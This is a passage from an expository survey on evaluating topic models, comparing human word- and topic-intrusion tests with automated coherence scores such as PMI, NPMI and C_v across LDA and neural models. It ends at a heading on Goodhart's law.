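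The CTM could also predict better than LDA even if the two had identical topics. Blei and Lafferty explain that a model like LDA predicts the rest of a document from the topics that its known words suggest, while the CTM also uses topics correlated with those. When a document is about geology, for example, the CTM can raise the probability of words about archaeology. Neither intrusion test shows participants these correlations. However, the correlations do not explain why the CTM's topics would be worse than LDA's.

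Words with several meanings are another possible cause. The model can predict "bank" in an article about rivers without representing which meaning is intended, but a person who sees "bank" in a list of six words has to settle on one meaning. Chang and colleagues found that precision tended to be lower when an item's words had more senses in WordNet, a lexical database of English. The correlation was −0.235, so the number of senses explains little of the difference between topics.

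### When the intruder is the problem

Chang and colleagues point out a possible flaw in their comparison. The intruder comes from another topic in the same model, and in a CTM that topic may be closely related to the one being tested. For instance, a model might have one topic for pets and another for farming, and give "sheep" a low probability in the first and a high one in the second. "Sheep" could then be chosen as the intruder among "dog, cat, horse". It would be much harder to spot than "apple", so precision would fall even though the topic is just as good.

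Related intruders may well explain part of the CTM's deficit, but they would have to be very common to explain a large one. As a rough estimate, suppose that people find 80 percent of ordinary intruders but only 17 percent of those from a related topic, the rate expected from guessing. Each related intruder then lowers the expected precision by 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63, so about 16 percent of a model's intruders would have to be related ones to lower its average by 0.1. In a model with 50 topics, if intruders come equally often from all the others, each topic would need about eight others that readers cannot distinguish from it. That seems like a lot for a general newspaper or an encyclopedia.

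Morstatter and Liu came across the same problem when they made topics by hand from words that occur almost only in sports news, or almost only in abstracts from the social sciences and humanities. They expected these to score better than any LDA topic, but the LDA topics had higher precision. They explained that the intruders came from the same field as the topic's other words, which confused people. The handmade topics may also not have been very coherent, since two words can both be typical of sports news and have little else in common. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. People were less accurate when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words, though the correlation was only −0.145.

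Related intruders are a less likely explanation for the CTM's poor results on topic intrusion. The planted topic has a low proportion in the document, and a topic closely related to the document's main topics would often have a higher proportion. But topic log odds also depend on how extreme a model's proportions are, and Chang and colleagues did not report the percentage of people who found the planted topic. Together, the two tests make it likely that the CTM's topics really were less meaningful to people, but they do not show by how much.

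The results also depend on who takes the test. Hoyle and colleagues describe a *New York Times* topic whose words include "condolences", "mourns", "heartfelt", "deepest" and "esteemed", which are typical of obituaries. People rated how closely the words were related at 2.6 out of 3 on average, but only 23 percent found the intruder. Morstatter and Liu call high precision a necessary condition for an interpretable topic, but anyone who knows the newspaper could still easily name this topic despite its low precision.

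### How many people a score needs

With eight people per item, model precision can only move in steps of 0.125, and it varies a good deal by chance. If each person independently finds the intruder with probability p, and S people answer, the standard error of the score is

√( p × (1 − p) / S ).

For p = 0.7 and S = 8, this is √(0.21/8), or about 0.16. A topic that 70 percent of all readers would solve has roughly a one in five chance of scoring 0.5 or less, and a 6 percent chance of a perfect score. Eight people can still distinguish such a topic from a meaningless one most of the time, because a group that is guessing would score 0.5 or more only 3 percent of the time. But eight are too few to rank topics whose values of p are closer together, so an analyst who used these scores to choose which topics to label would get many borderline cases wrong.

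More answers help, but scores for single topics remain noisy. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) automated the task in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* and also collected about 12 more answers for each of 600 topics from the 2009 experiment. They randomly split the people who had judged each topic into two groups and computed model precision separately for each. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.735 for Wikipedia and 0.770 for news. Some of the disagreement may arise because each of the original eight people had seen a slightly different version of the topic. However, this variation also prevents one badly chosen intruder from spoiling a topic's whole score.

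Comparing two models is easier than comparing two topics, because the errors partly cancel out over many topics. Hoyle and colleagues used simulations to work out how many people such a comparison needs. They assumed that people find the intruder 85 percent of the time in a coherent topic and one time in six in an incoherent one. Both simulated models had 50 topics, but one had four fewer coherent topics, which lowers its expected precision by 4/50 × (0.85 − 0.17), or about 0.055. They concluded that a study needs at least 15 people per topic to have a 90 percent chance of detecting this difference, and that the 2009 study had too few. Their appendix gives 15 as the number for a task in which people rate topics, and 25 for word intrusion.

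On the same assumptions, eight people would detect the difference a little less than half the time. Small differences between two of the 2009 models could therefore easily be due to chance. The CTM's poor results are less likely to be due to chance, because they appeared on both collections and in both tests.

### Neither test involves a label

Word intrusion tests whether a topic's top words belong together, and topic intrusion tests whether the topic fits the documents that the model assigned to it. Participants did not have to name the topics in either test. Giving a topic a title adds the claim that the title describes what the words have in common, which neither test checks.

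In the animal example, people will choose "apple" whether they think of the group as "animals", "mammals" or "pets and livestock". If all eight people answer correctly, the topic has a model precision of 1, but this gives no reason to prefer one of these labels to the others. Replacing "apple" with "sparrow" might give one, because a person could no longer find the intruder from the label "animals" alone but could still find it from "mammals".

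Topic intrusion comes closer than word intrusion to testing whether a label is true of the documents, but it shows people lists of words, not titles. Later experiments with planted labels tested the titles themselves. For example, one LDA topic from the State of the Union addresses looks like "Panama Canal" but also covers the earlier railroad. People who read the opening of a speech about the railroad would probably accept this topic and reject the planted one, so the topic would get a perfect score even though its title is wrong for that speech.

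## Coherence scores as substitutes for human judges

Word intrusion needs new participants for every new topic model, so comparing ten settings of a model means paying for ten rounds of answers. Held-out likelihood requires no participants. After 2009, researchers looked for a number, called a coherence score, that a program could compute from a topic's top words and that would match people's judgments of those words. Nearly all coherence scores assume that words people see as belonging together also tend to occur together in text.

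Machine translation researchers had found formulas that agreed well with human judges, which let them evaluate translation systems on a large scale. Inspired by this, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) hoped to do the same for topics in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*.

### Ratings and Wikipedia counts

To get human judgments to compare the scores with, Newman and colleagues fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books, picked 237 topics at random, and had nine people rate each one from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). The instructions described a useful topic as meaningful, similar to a subject heading and easy to label, so the ratings are more closely related to naming than word-intrusion results are. All nine gave a 3 to "space, earth, moon, science, scientist, light, nasa, mission, planet, mars" and a 1 to "king, bond, berry, bill, ray, rate, james, treas, byrd, key".

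They then tried 15 ways of predicting the ratings, using the dictionary WordNet, Wikipedia and Google. The most consistent was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Mei and colleagues had already used to match labels to topics:

PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

Here p(a, b) is the probability that a stretch of ten consecutive words in Wikipedia contains both a and b. A topic's top ten words form 45 pairs, and the topic's score is the mean or median PMI of those pairs. The text that supplies the counts, in this case Wikipedia, is called the reference corpus.

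Median PMI scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings on news and 0.74 on books, where 1 would mean the same order. A single rater's correlation with the other eight was 0.79 on news and 0.82 on books, so PMI predicted the group's opinion almost as well as another person would. Counting how often a topic's words appeared in the titles of Google results did slightly better on news, at 0.80, but only reached 0.51 on books. However, Newman and colleagues had chosen these collections because they produce topics of unusually varied quality, which makes the topics easier to rank correctly.

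### Counts from the training documents

Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, wanted a score that needed no outside text. They worked with 300,000 abstracts of grants and papers from the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. Two experts from its institute for neurological disorders examined 148 of the model's 500 topics. They saw each topic's top 30 words, typical phrases and most probable documents. They could call a research topic good only if the documents discussed the concept that the words suggested, a check that few other coherence studies required.

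The experts judged 90 topics good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. The most common fault was chaining, which they found in 23 topics. For example, "acids" goes with both "fatty" and "nucleic", but fatty acids and nucleic acids are different subjects. Chained topics can pass the word-intrusion test. Ten other experts saw a topic that mixed words about cannabis with "cxcr4" and "sdf1", which are connected to the rest only through the word "receptors". Eight still found the planted word, "virus".

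Two words from different parts of a chain rarely occur in the same document, so a program can detect the fault by counting documents:

score = Σ log( (D(a, b) + 1) / D(b) ), summed over all pairs in which b ranks above a in the topic.

D(b) is the number of training documents that contain b, and D(a, b) is the number that contain both words. Each term is roughly the log of the probability that a document with b also contains a. Adding 1 avoids taking the log of zero. One of the lowest-scoring topics began "aging, lifespan, globin". The word "aging" occurred in 487 documents, and just over 50 of them also contained "lifespan", so that pair contributed about −2.2. No document contained both "aging" and "globin", a blood protein, so that pair contributed log(1/487), or −6.2.

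Given a random good topic and a random flawed one, this score ranks the good one higher 87 percent of the time. Ranking by the number of words assigned to each topic does so 79 percent of the time, because small topics tend to be bad, and ranking by PMI does so 64 percent of the time. The score also predicted which topics the experts would call bad much better than word-intrusion results from ten other experts did. Mimno and colleagues drew their intruders at random from the whole collection, which probably made them easier to spot than the intruders used in 2009. Even so, this is good evidence that a computed score can sometimes detect faults that a test with people misses.

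### Normalizing for rare words

PMI tends to be higher for rare words. In 2014, Lau and colleagues compared two Wikipedia topics that had both received the highest possible human rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, PMI gave "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" a score of 0.61 but "album, band, music, release, song" only 0.37, because the second topic's words are much more common. They proposed using normalized PMI (NPMI), which the linguist Gerlof Bouma had introduced in 2009:

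NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / −log p(a, b)

It ranges from −1 for words that never occur together to 1 for words that occur only together, with 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the two topics now scored 0.59 and 0.56.

The following pairs of words are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Pair | p(a) and p(b) | p(a, b) | PMI | −log p(a, b) | NPMI |
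|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, sometimes together | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3.00 | 6.21 | 0.48 |
| Common words, usually together | 0.01 | 0.008 | 4.38 | 4.83 | 0.91 |
| Rare words, usually together | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 8.99 | 9.43 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, each word occurs with its partner 80 percent of the time. PMI is twice as high for the rare pair, but NPMI is almost the same for both, so normalizing removes most of the advantage rare words get.

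NPMI still favors jargon. Technical terms seldom occur outside their own field, so they often resemble the rare pair in the table, while everyday words like "school" and "money" occur in many contexts and resemble the first pair. A topic full of jargon can therefore have a higher NPMI than a topic that any reader could name.

Conversely, a topic that a specialist could name at once can score badly if the reference corpus hardly covers its field, because two specialized terms may never occur together there. How low the score falls depends partly on the tiny constant, usually 10⁻¹², that programs add to p(a, b) to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With 10⁻¹², two words that never occur together get an NPMI of −0.67 if each has a probability of 0.01, but only −0.33 if each has a probability of 0.0001. Lim and Lauw (2024) argue in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations* that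 researchers have underestimated the constant's effect.

### A search through 237,912 scores

By 2015 there were several competing scores, each tested on different ratings. In *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015) split these scores into interchangeable components, such as the methods for counting words, comparing them and averaging the results. They tried 237,912 combinations and settings on six sets of topics that people had already rated.

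The winner, called C_v, compares words indirectly. Two competing car brands may seldom appear in the same text, but both appear near "road" and "speed". The program therefore computes the NPMI of each top word with every top word, counting words as occurring together if they fall within a stretch of 110 words. For the topic "game, sport, ball, team", this gives each word a list of four numbers. The program adds the four lists together, measures how similar each word's list is to the total (using the cosine of the angle between them), and averages the four similarities.

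With Wikipedia as the reference corpus, the average correlations with human ratings were as follows:

| Score | Topics shown as ten words | Topics shown as five words | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_v | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| NPMI | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| PMI | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Score of Mimno and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

A search this large may find a combination that fits the available ratings by chance. Röder and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one of the six sets of ratings at a time, and C_v or a close variant always had the best average on the other five. But this only shows that the result didn't depend on any single set.

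New ratings were less favorable to C_v. In *Evaluating Topic Quality with Posterior Variability*, Xing, Paul and Carenini (2019) had people rate 100 LDA topics from each of three collections. The average correlation with their ratings was 0.62 for NPMI and 0.25 for C_v. DICE Research, which hosts an online version of Röder and colleagues' software, now advises against using C_v because of "known issues". One problem may have been a setting that Lim and Lauw mention in a footnote. Until September 2022, the software squared the NPMI values, although the published version of C_v does not. Squaring makes negative values positive, so words that appear together less often than expected by chance could count as related.

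Xing and colleagues also proposed a score that ignores the words. Gibbs sampling gives a slightly different estimate of a document's topic proportions in each round. For a good topic, these estimates are steady in documents about its subject and erratic in the others, while for a bad topic they are about equally erratic everywhere. The score measures this contrast, and its average correlation with the ratings was 0.72. It tended to overrate bad topics, while NPMI tended to underrate good ones.

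### Whole models and single topics

People use coherence scores to decide which of several models has better topics and whether a particular topic is any good. The 2014 paper by Lau and colleagues shows that the scores work much better for comparing models than for judging individual topics.

They began by automating word intrusion. For each of the six words in an item, a program computed how strongly the word was associated with the other five, using PMI and two kinds of conditional probability. A ranking model then learned to use these numbers to identify the intruder. It needed no human answers for training, because the researchers knew which word had been planted. They compared the program's success on the topics from 2009 with that of the original participants. They also had about eight people give each of these topics a new rating on a three-point scale, and compared the ratings with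 coherence scores.

The table gives correlations for Wikipedia topics and then for news topics. The reference corpus always came from the same source as the topics.

| Comparison | Whole models | Single topics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated intrusion and human intrusion | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.55, 0.60 |
| NPMI and human ratings | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.64, 0.74 |
| Human intrusion and human ratings | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.67, 0.64 |

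For the middle column, Lau and colleagues averaged each model's topic scores and compared the averages. The correlation for automated intrusion fell to about 0.8 when the reference corpus came from the other source. For single topics, the automated intrusion correlation stayed between 0.55 and 0.65 with either corpus, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 between two groups of people doing the same task. NPMI did better against the ratings, correlating with them slightly more strongly than a single human rater did with the other raters (about 0.63).

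Averaging raises the correlation because a program's errors on different topics partly cancel out. Suppose that there are two models with three topics each:

| Topic | Human score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, topic 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Model A, topic 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model A, topic 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Model A, average** | **0.8** | **0.8** |
| Model B, topic 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Model B, topic 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
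| Model B, topic 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Model B, average** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

The program gets both averages exactly right, but it ranks the topics within each model in reverse order. Someone relying on it would choose the right model but would pick the worst topic in model A when looking for the best.

More realistic numbers give correlations close to the real ones. Suppose that human scores for single topics have a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the program's score is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation for single topics is then

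0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.6.

Averaged over 100 topics, the error shrinks to 0.4/√100, or 0.04. If the models' average human scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation for whole models is

0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.93.

The program is no better at judging individual topics than before. The high figures are also less certain than those for single topics, because they come from only nine models per collection.

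A label belongs to one topic, so anyone relying on a particular label needs the lower figure. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that the program and the people agree about which of two random topics is better about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the same calculation, groups of people agree with each other about 77 percent of the time, so some of the uncertainty comes from the human judgments themselves. Coherence scores, like the intrusion tests, do not test the label itself.

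### When ratings and intrusion disagree

For single topics, the two human measures had a correlation of only about 0.65, so a coherence score can't match both perfectly. Lau and colleagues looked at Wikipedia topics where the two measures differed widely. The words below include the planted one, which the raters did not see, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Words in the intrusion test | Rating | Intrusion |
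|---|---|---|
| business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| census, ethnic, female, male, population, village | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist | 0.14 | 1.00 |

In the first topic, people tended to choose "loch" as the intruder, although it is one of the topic's own words, as they did with "taxis" in the topic about lawmaking. Raters mostly overlook a single odd word when the others fit together. In the second topic, the planted word, "village", happens to fit a topic about censuses. In the third, everyone found the planted word, evidently "unionist", although the remaining words share no subject.

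For naming, the ratings are the better guide in all three cases. An analyst could reasonably call the first two topics "companies" and "population statistics", while the third has a perfect intrusion score but no obvious name. But a high rating can hide a problem, for instance if "loch" appears because the topic covers some documents about Scotland.

### From measure to target

Once a program could compute coherence, researchers could build models to increase it. Mimno and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced their score. In their model, assigning a word to a topic raises the probability of that word, as in ordinary LDA, and of other words that often occur in the same documents. Assigning "lifespan" to a topic, for instance, would also raise the probability of "aging".

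The new model had higher average coherence than LDA, and its ten worst topics had better scores. LDA eventually overtook it at predicting held-out documents, another case in which the model that predicted better did not have the better-looking topics. Mimno and colleagues recognized that a score might stop being a good measure once a model was designed to raise it, so they asked their experts to judge topics from both models without knowing which model each came from. The score still predicted which topics the experts would call bad. However, the experts called 13.5 percent of the new model's topics bad, compared with 16.5 percent for LDA, so the clear gain in the score had produced at most a small gain for readers. With about 100 topics from each model, this difference could easily be due to chance.

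Few later researchers repeated this check with people. According to Lim and Lauw, most papers on topic models now rely on automated coherence scores, largely because they avoid slow and expensive studies with human participants. The case for the scores was reasonable. Several groups had validated them against human judgments, and for whole models the agreement was very high. Anyone with the same topics, reference corpus and settings would get the same score, whereas two groups of people would judge the topics differently. The scores were also quick to compute. Röder and colleagues needed about six minutes to compute NPMI for 100 topics with all of Wikipedia as the reference corpus, and 14 seconds for the score of Mimno and colleagues. Lim and Lauw used coherence scores to build and evaluate word lists for millions of neurons in language models, far more than people could have judged.

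Lim and Lauw's own study with 40 participants gives the scores moderate support. Each participant saw 100 ten-word lists and sorted the words in each list into related groups. Lim and Lauw generated the lists directly from word counts so that the results would not depend on any one topic model. The scores correlated moderately to well with participants' answers, but this varied with the reference corpus. Scores based on Wikipedia counts matched their answers better than scores based on counts from scientific abstracts, even though most participants had some scientific background. One of the eight groups of participants showed little or no correlation, which Lim and Lauw connect with differences in how well people said they knew English.

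The early validation studies used topics from LDA and closely related models. Researchers later applied the same scores to neural topic models, where the scores matched human judgments much less closely.

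## Where coherence scores and human judgement part

Neural topic models became a busy research area after 2015, and researchers mostly justified them by coherence scores. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers that each proposed a neural topic model, mentioned interpretability, and compared the new topics with those of an existing model. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation of them.

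The papers' coherence scores were also hard to compare. Twenty-six papers used NPMI, but only 10 of the 40 clearly stated their reference corpus. Several counted two words as co-occurring if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a setting that nobody had checked against human judgments for NPMI. Only 11 papers reported repeated runs or significance tests.

Even a carefully computed score might not mean the same thing for a neural model as for LDA, since some neural models had NPMI values well above any that researchers had compared with human judgments. Hoyle and colleagues also worried, on theoretical grounds, about the word embeddings that many neural models use. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had shown in 2014 that several kinds of embedding are, in effect, compressed tables of PMI values. A model that builds topics from embeddings could therefore group words because their PMI is high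 in general, even if they explain little about the documents.

### One old model and two new ones

To find out whether people agreed with the scores, Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE (D-VAE) and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM). D-VAE resembles LDA but uses a neural network to infer each document's topics, and its topics are lists of word weights that need not be probabilities. ETM represents topics and words in the same embedding space and makes a word probable in a topic if the two are close together.

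They trained the models on 28,500 Wikipedia articles and 273,100 *New York Times* articles, and tried 164 settings for each type of model. As was normal in the field, they kept the settings with the highest NPMI, after excluding neural models whose topics largely repeated one another. This left 50 topics per model for each collection.

Workers recruited online then judged the topics. Some rated, from 1 to 3, how closely a topic's top ten words were related. Others did a word-intrusion test with five of the top ten words and one intruder. Everyone also said whether they were familiar with the words.

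D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI, and LDA clearly had the second highest. The models were much closer in the human judgments. Average ratings lay between 2.5 and 2.8, and people found between 70 and 80 percent of the intruders. LDA did better in the ratings, while D-VAE did better in word intrusion, so only the intrusion results would support an analyst's choice of D-VAE for its NPMI.

For single topics, the rank correlations between coherence scores and human judgments were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5:

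| | NPMI, *New York Times* counts | NPMI, Wikipedia counts | C_v, *New York Times* counts | C_v, Wikipedia counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, *New York Times* topics | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Intrusion, Wikipedia topics | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Ratings, *New York Times* topics | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Ratings, Wikipedia topics | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Wikipedia counts worked better even for topics from the newspaper. In 2014, Lau and colleagues had found instead that text from the same source as the topics gave the highest correlations.

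### How often a score points to a difference that people don't see

Hoyle and colleagues used a simulation to examine whether a significant difference in coherence between two models means that people would notice a difference too. They pooled the 150 topics from one collection, drew two random sets of 50, and treated the sets as the output of two models. They then tested whether the sets differed significantly in coherence and whether they differed meaningfully in the human judgments, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

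With the best combination of score and reference corpus, 19 percent of the significant differences in coherence had no matching difference in the human judgments. For NPMI, the figure was between 31 and 48 percent, depending on the task and the reference corpus. When NPMI showed no significant difference, the human judgments still showed one between 47 and 78 percent of the time. This is partly because the human test used every person's answer to each topic, while the NPMI test had only one score per topic, and smaller differences become significant with more data.

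These error rates apply to models of similar quality, because both sets came from the same pool of topics. Errors would be less common when comparing a good model with a very bad one. But researchers usually compare new models with others of similar quality, like the three in this experiment, so the simulation is a fair test of how they use the scores.

### Obscure words

D-VAE's high NPMI came partly from its use of less familiar words. People were familiar with the words in LDA and ETM topics more than 90 percent of the time, but with those in D-VAE topics only 70 percent of the time. Across all topics, coherence scores were negatively correlated (−0.29) with the share of people who knew the words.

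The topics with the highest NPMI on Wikipedia illustrate this. Each topic's NPMI is calculated from its top five words.

| Model | Top words | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | album, band, music, song, released | 0.29 |
| LDA | tropical, storm, hurricane, cyclone, depression | 0.39 |
| D-VAE | tropical, landfall, cyclone, utc, weakening | 0.45 |
| D-VAE | spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae | 0.46 |

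D-VAE and LDA both have a topic about tropical storms. D-VAE's version scores higher, although "utc", the abbreviation for a time standard, is less informative to a reader than "hurricane". The fungus topic benefits from NPMI's bias toward jargon and scores higher than any LDA topic.

An obscure topic may still be a good one. People who knew the words of the fungus topic rated it 2.6 on average, compared with 2.1 among those who did not, and a mycologist could name it immediately. When Hoyle and colleagues removed answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's results improved substantially in both tasks. Part of its lead in NPMI may therefore reflect topics that specialists would find more coherent.

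Removing these answers also brought the scores closer to the human judgments. For newspaper topics, the correlation between ratings and NPMI computed from Wikipedia counts rose from 0.48 to 0.59. But even the most reliable score showed a false difference about one time in six, so unfamiliar words explain only some of the disagreement.

### Topics that only an insider can read

Other topics consist of ordinary words that make sense together only to someone who knows the collection. Only 23 percent of people found the intruder in each of two such topics from the *New York Times*, LDA's real estate listings ("bedroom", "bath", "taxes") and D-VAE's death notices ("condolences", "esteemed"). Both topics have a high NPMI (0.30 and 0.38) because the newspaper often prints these words close together.

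The intrusion test is at least as much at fault as NPMI for the disagreement over these two topics, since a regular reader of the newspaper could name both. The high NPMI correctly indicates that the words belong together in this newspaper, whereas the intrusion result suggests that they are close to meaningless. Raters scored the death notices higher than the listings, which got only 2.0 out of 3.

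Another D-VAE topic had the opposite problem. Its words are "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr, 9mo, nyse, outst, dec", mostly abbreviations from company earnings reports. People rated it 1.6, but 77 percent found the intruder. They could probably spot an ordinary word among the abbreviations without knowing what the abbreviations were about. A topic can therefore pass the word-intrusion test even though most people couldn't name it, just as a topic that an insider could name can fail.

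Checking whether people know the words does not solve this, because nearly everyone knows "bath" and "taxes", including people who don't know the newspaper. Hoyle and colleagues describe coherence as "calling out a latent concept in the mind of a reader", so it depends on the reader as well as the words. They concluded that researchers should test topic models with the people and on the tasks the models are meant for. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) makes the same case for content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories to study them.

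### Six models and ten philosophy students

In 2026, Prouteau and colleagues tested topics from a specialized field, the philosophy of science, on ten undergraduate philosophy students with training in it. The topics came from 16,917 articles published in eight journals between 1931 and 2017. Five students did a word-intrusion test and five did a new test called topic word mixing, and together they gave nearly 4,000 answers.

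The study compared six methods, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics:

- LDA.
- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of word frequencies as the product of two smaller ones.
- CFMF, which groups documents by their words and picks out the words most typical of each group.
- CFMF-emb, which does the same but groups the documents by their embeddings.
- Top2Vec, which places documents and words in one embedding space, finds clusters of documents, and lists the words closest to the center of each.
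- BERTopic, which also clusters document embeddings, but lists the words that are unusually frequent in each cluster.

Each word-intrusion item had four of a topic's top words and one intruder. Prouteau and colleagues chose intruders about as common in the collection as the topic's own words, so that rarity would not reveal the intruder. The table shows the range of average C_v scores across the three model sizes and the ranking by intrusion accuracy.

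| Method | C_v | Rank in word intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 | 6 (accuracy 0.693) |
| CFMF | 0.69–0.72 | 5 (accuracy 0.796) |
| CFMF-emb | 0.67–0.70 | 2 |
| NMF | 0.59–0.67 | 3 |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 | 1 (accuracy 0.900) |
| LDA | 0.47–0.55 | 4 |

Top2Vec had the highest coherence but the lowest accuracy, while BERTopic had the highest accuracy and the second-lowest coherence. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy is −0.6, but with only six methods, a correlation this negative would occur by chance about one time in eight. The confidence intervals for individual methods are also wide. There is fairly good evidence that Top2Vec did worse than the best methods, but the order of those in the middle is uncertain.

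The study tested only one coherence score, C_v, using word counts from the philosophy articles alone. C_v had already matched human ratings poorly in the 2019 study by Xing and colleagues, so NPMI might have matched the students' judgements better. A broader reference corpus might also have helped, since Prouteau and colleagues themselves suspect that counts from a specialized collection are not enough.

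They also checked whether some methods had intruders that were harder to spot. They used embeddings to measure how similar each intruder was to the topic's top words, then adjusted the accuracies for the slight tendency of similar intruders to fool people. The adjustment lowered BERTopic's accuracy by 1.35 percentage points and left the ranking of the methods unchanged. A much larger effect was unlikely, because similarity accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in accuracy. Harder intruders also don't explain Top2Vec's poor result, since its intruders were, if anything, easier than those of most other methods.

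### Can people tell two topics apart?

Word intrusion tests one topic at a time, so a model can score well even if several of its topics cover the same subject. But a label should also distinguish its topic from the others. If readers cannot tell two topics apart, different labels will suggest a distinction that is not there.

The usual way to detect such overlap is a number called topic diversity:

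diversity = number of different words among all the topics' top words / (number of topics × top words per topic)

A model with ten topics of ten words each has a diversity of 0.9 if its lists contain 90 different words. But two lists can use different words for the same subject, so Prouteau and colleagues designed topic word mixing, a test in which people see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the sets contain the top eight words of a single topic. The others combine the top four words from each of two topics, chosen from the pairs that are most similar in meaning.

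Splitting a list of eight words by topic is hard, so four of the words appear in bold. In a mixed list, the bold words all come from one of the two topics. In a single-topic list, they are chosen at random. Participants only have to decide whether the bold words differ in subject from the others.

The students found this difficult. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for word intrusion (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Top2Vec did best, with an F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines the share of relevant lists that people identify with the share of their identifications that are correct. CFMF-emb came second with 0.75, and the other four methods had similar scores. Top2Vec also had almost perfect diversity, between 0.98 and 1.00, so it ranked first on both measures. CFMF had higher diversity than CFMF-emb, but people found the topics of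 CFMF-emb easier to tell apart.

Prouteau and colleagues suggest that word mixing also partly measures coherence, since a single topic with unrelated words might look like two. If so, Top2Vec's success in word mixing is puzzling, because its topics did worst in word intrusion. Its topics may be more coherent than the intrusion test suggested, which would make C_v less wrong about them than it appears. Or they may be so far apart that people can distinguish them even when each contains odd words. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that C_v's high rating of Top2Vec agreed with the word-mixing results and disagreed with the word-intrusion results.

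### What coherence scores can still do

The uncertainty of human judgments is a weak defense of coherence scores, because random variation in people's ratings cannot explain correlations below 0.5. In the experiment by Hoyle and colleagues, one person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with the average of everyone else's. When people agree this well, averaging at least 15 ratings per topic removes most of the random variation, and a perfect score could reach a correlation well above 0.9. The disagreement between ratings and word intrusion is a better defense, because no score can match two tests that favor different models.

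The choice of topics also lowers the correlations. Hoyle and colleagues selected each model for its high NPMI, and people rated most of the resulting topics well. It is harder to rank topics that are all fairly good than to separate good ones from bad ones. In the earlier example, where the program's random error had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the human scores one of 0.3, the correlation was 0.6. If the topics are more alike and the human scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it falls to

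0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45,

although the program is no worse than before. This could account for much of the difference between the correlations of 2014 and those of 2021. It is little comfort to someone choosing between good models, however, because that person faces the same narrow range.

Coherence scores are most useful for finding very bad topics. NPMI underrates many good topics, but Xing and colleagues found that it worked relatively well on topics that people had rated poorly. A low NPMI is therefore a reason to inspect a topic, but not to discard it unread. One LDA topic from the *New York Times* begins "city, mayor, state, new_york" and has an NPMI of only 0.09, yet everyone found the intruder and it would be easy to label "local government". A cutoff of 0.2 would remove this topic and keep the unreadable list of earnings abbreviations, which scored 0.56. These are among the most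 extreme disagreements in the study, so a cutoff would usually do better.

Embeddings might improve coherence scores. Prouteau and colleagues propose measuring how similar a topic's words are in embeddings trained on very large amounts of text, which reflect more general knowledge than co-occurrence counts from a single collection. "City" and "mayor" would then count as related even if they seldom occur within ten words of each other. But when Xing and colleagues tested an older score that compares words by their typical contexts, its average correlation with human ratings was only 0.42, well below NPMI's. That score built its word representations from PMI or NPMI values, so modern embeddings might do better. However, a score based on embeddings could favor topic models that use similar embeddings, whether or not their topics are easier to understand.

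Coherence scores are also a poor guide to whether a topic is useful for sorting documents. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) had people work out what category a topic represented and judge how well other documents fitted it. They measured how closely these judgments matched the model's estimates for each topic. The rank correlation between NPMI and this agreement was −0.15 for Wikipedia articles and 0.01 for summaries of US congressional bills.

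The figure for the bills is weak evidence against NPMI, because one person's results had a correlation of only 0.09 with those of the others. For Wikipedia, that correlation was 0.41, so there was some agreement for a good score to predict. But each collection had only 24 topics, so both figures are quite uncertain. LDA did better than both newer models in the study, and BERTopic, the best method in the philosophy students' intrusion test, did worst. The two tests used different collections, but the results suggest that a method can produce coherent word lists without assigning documents to topics as readers would.

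### Was this Goodhart's law?

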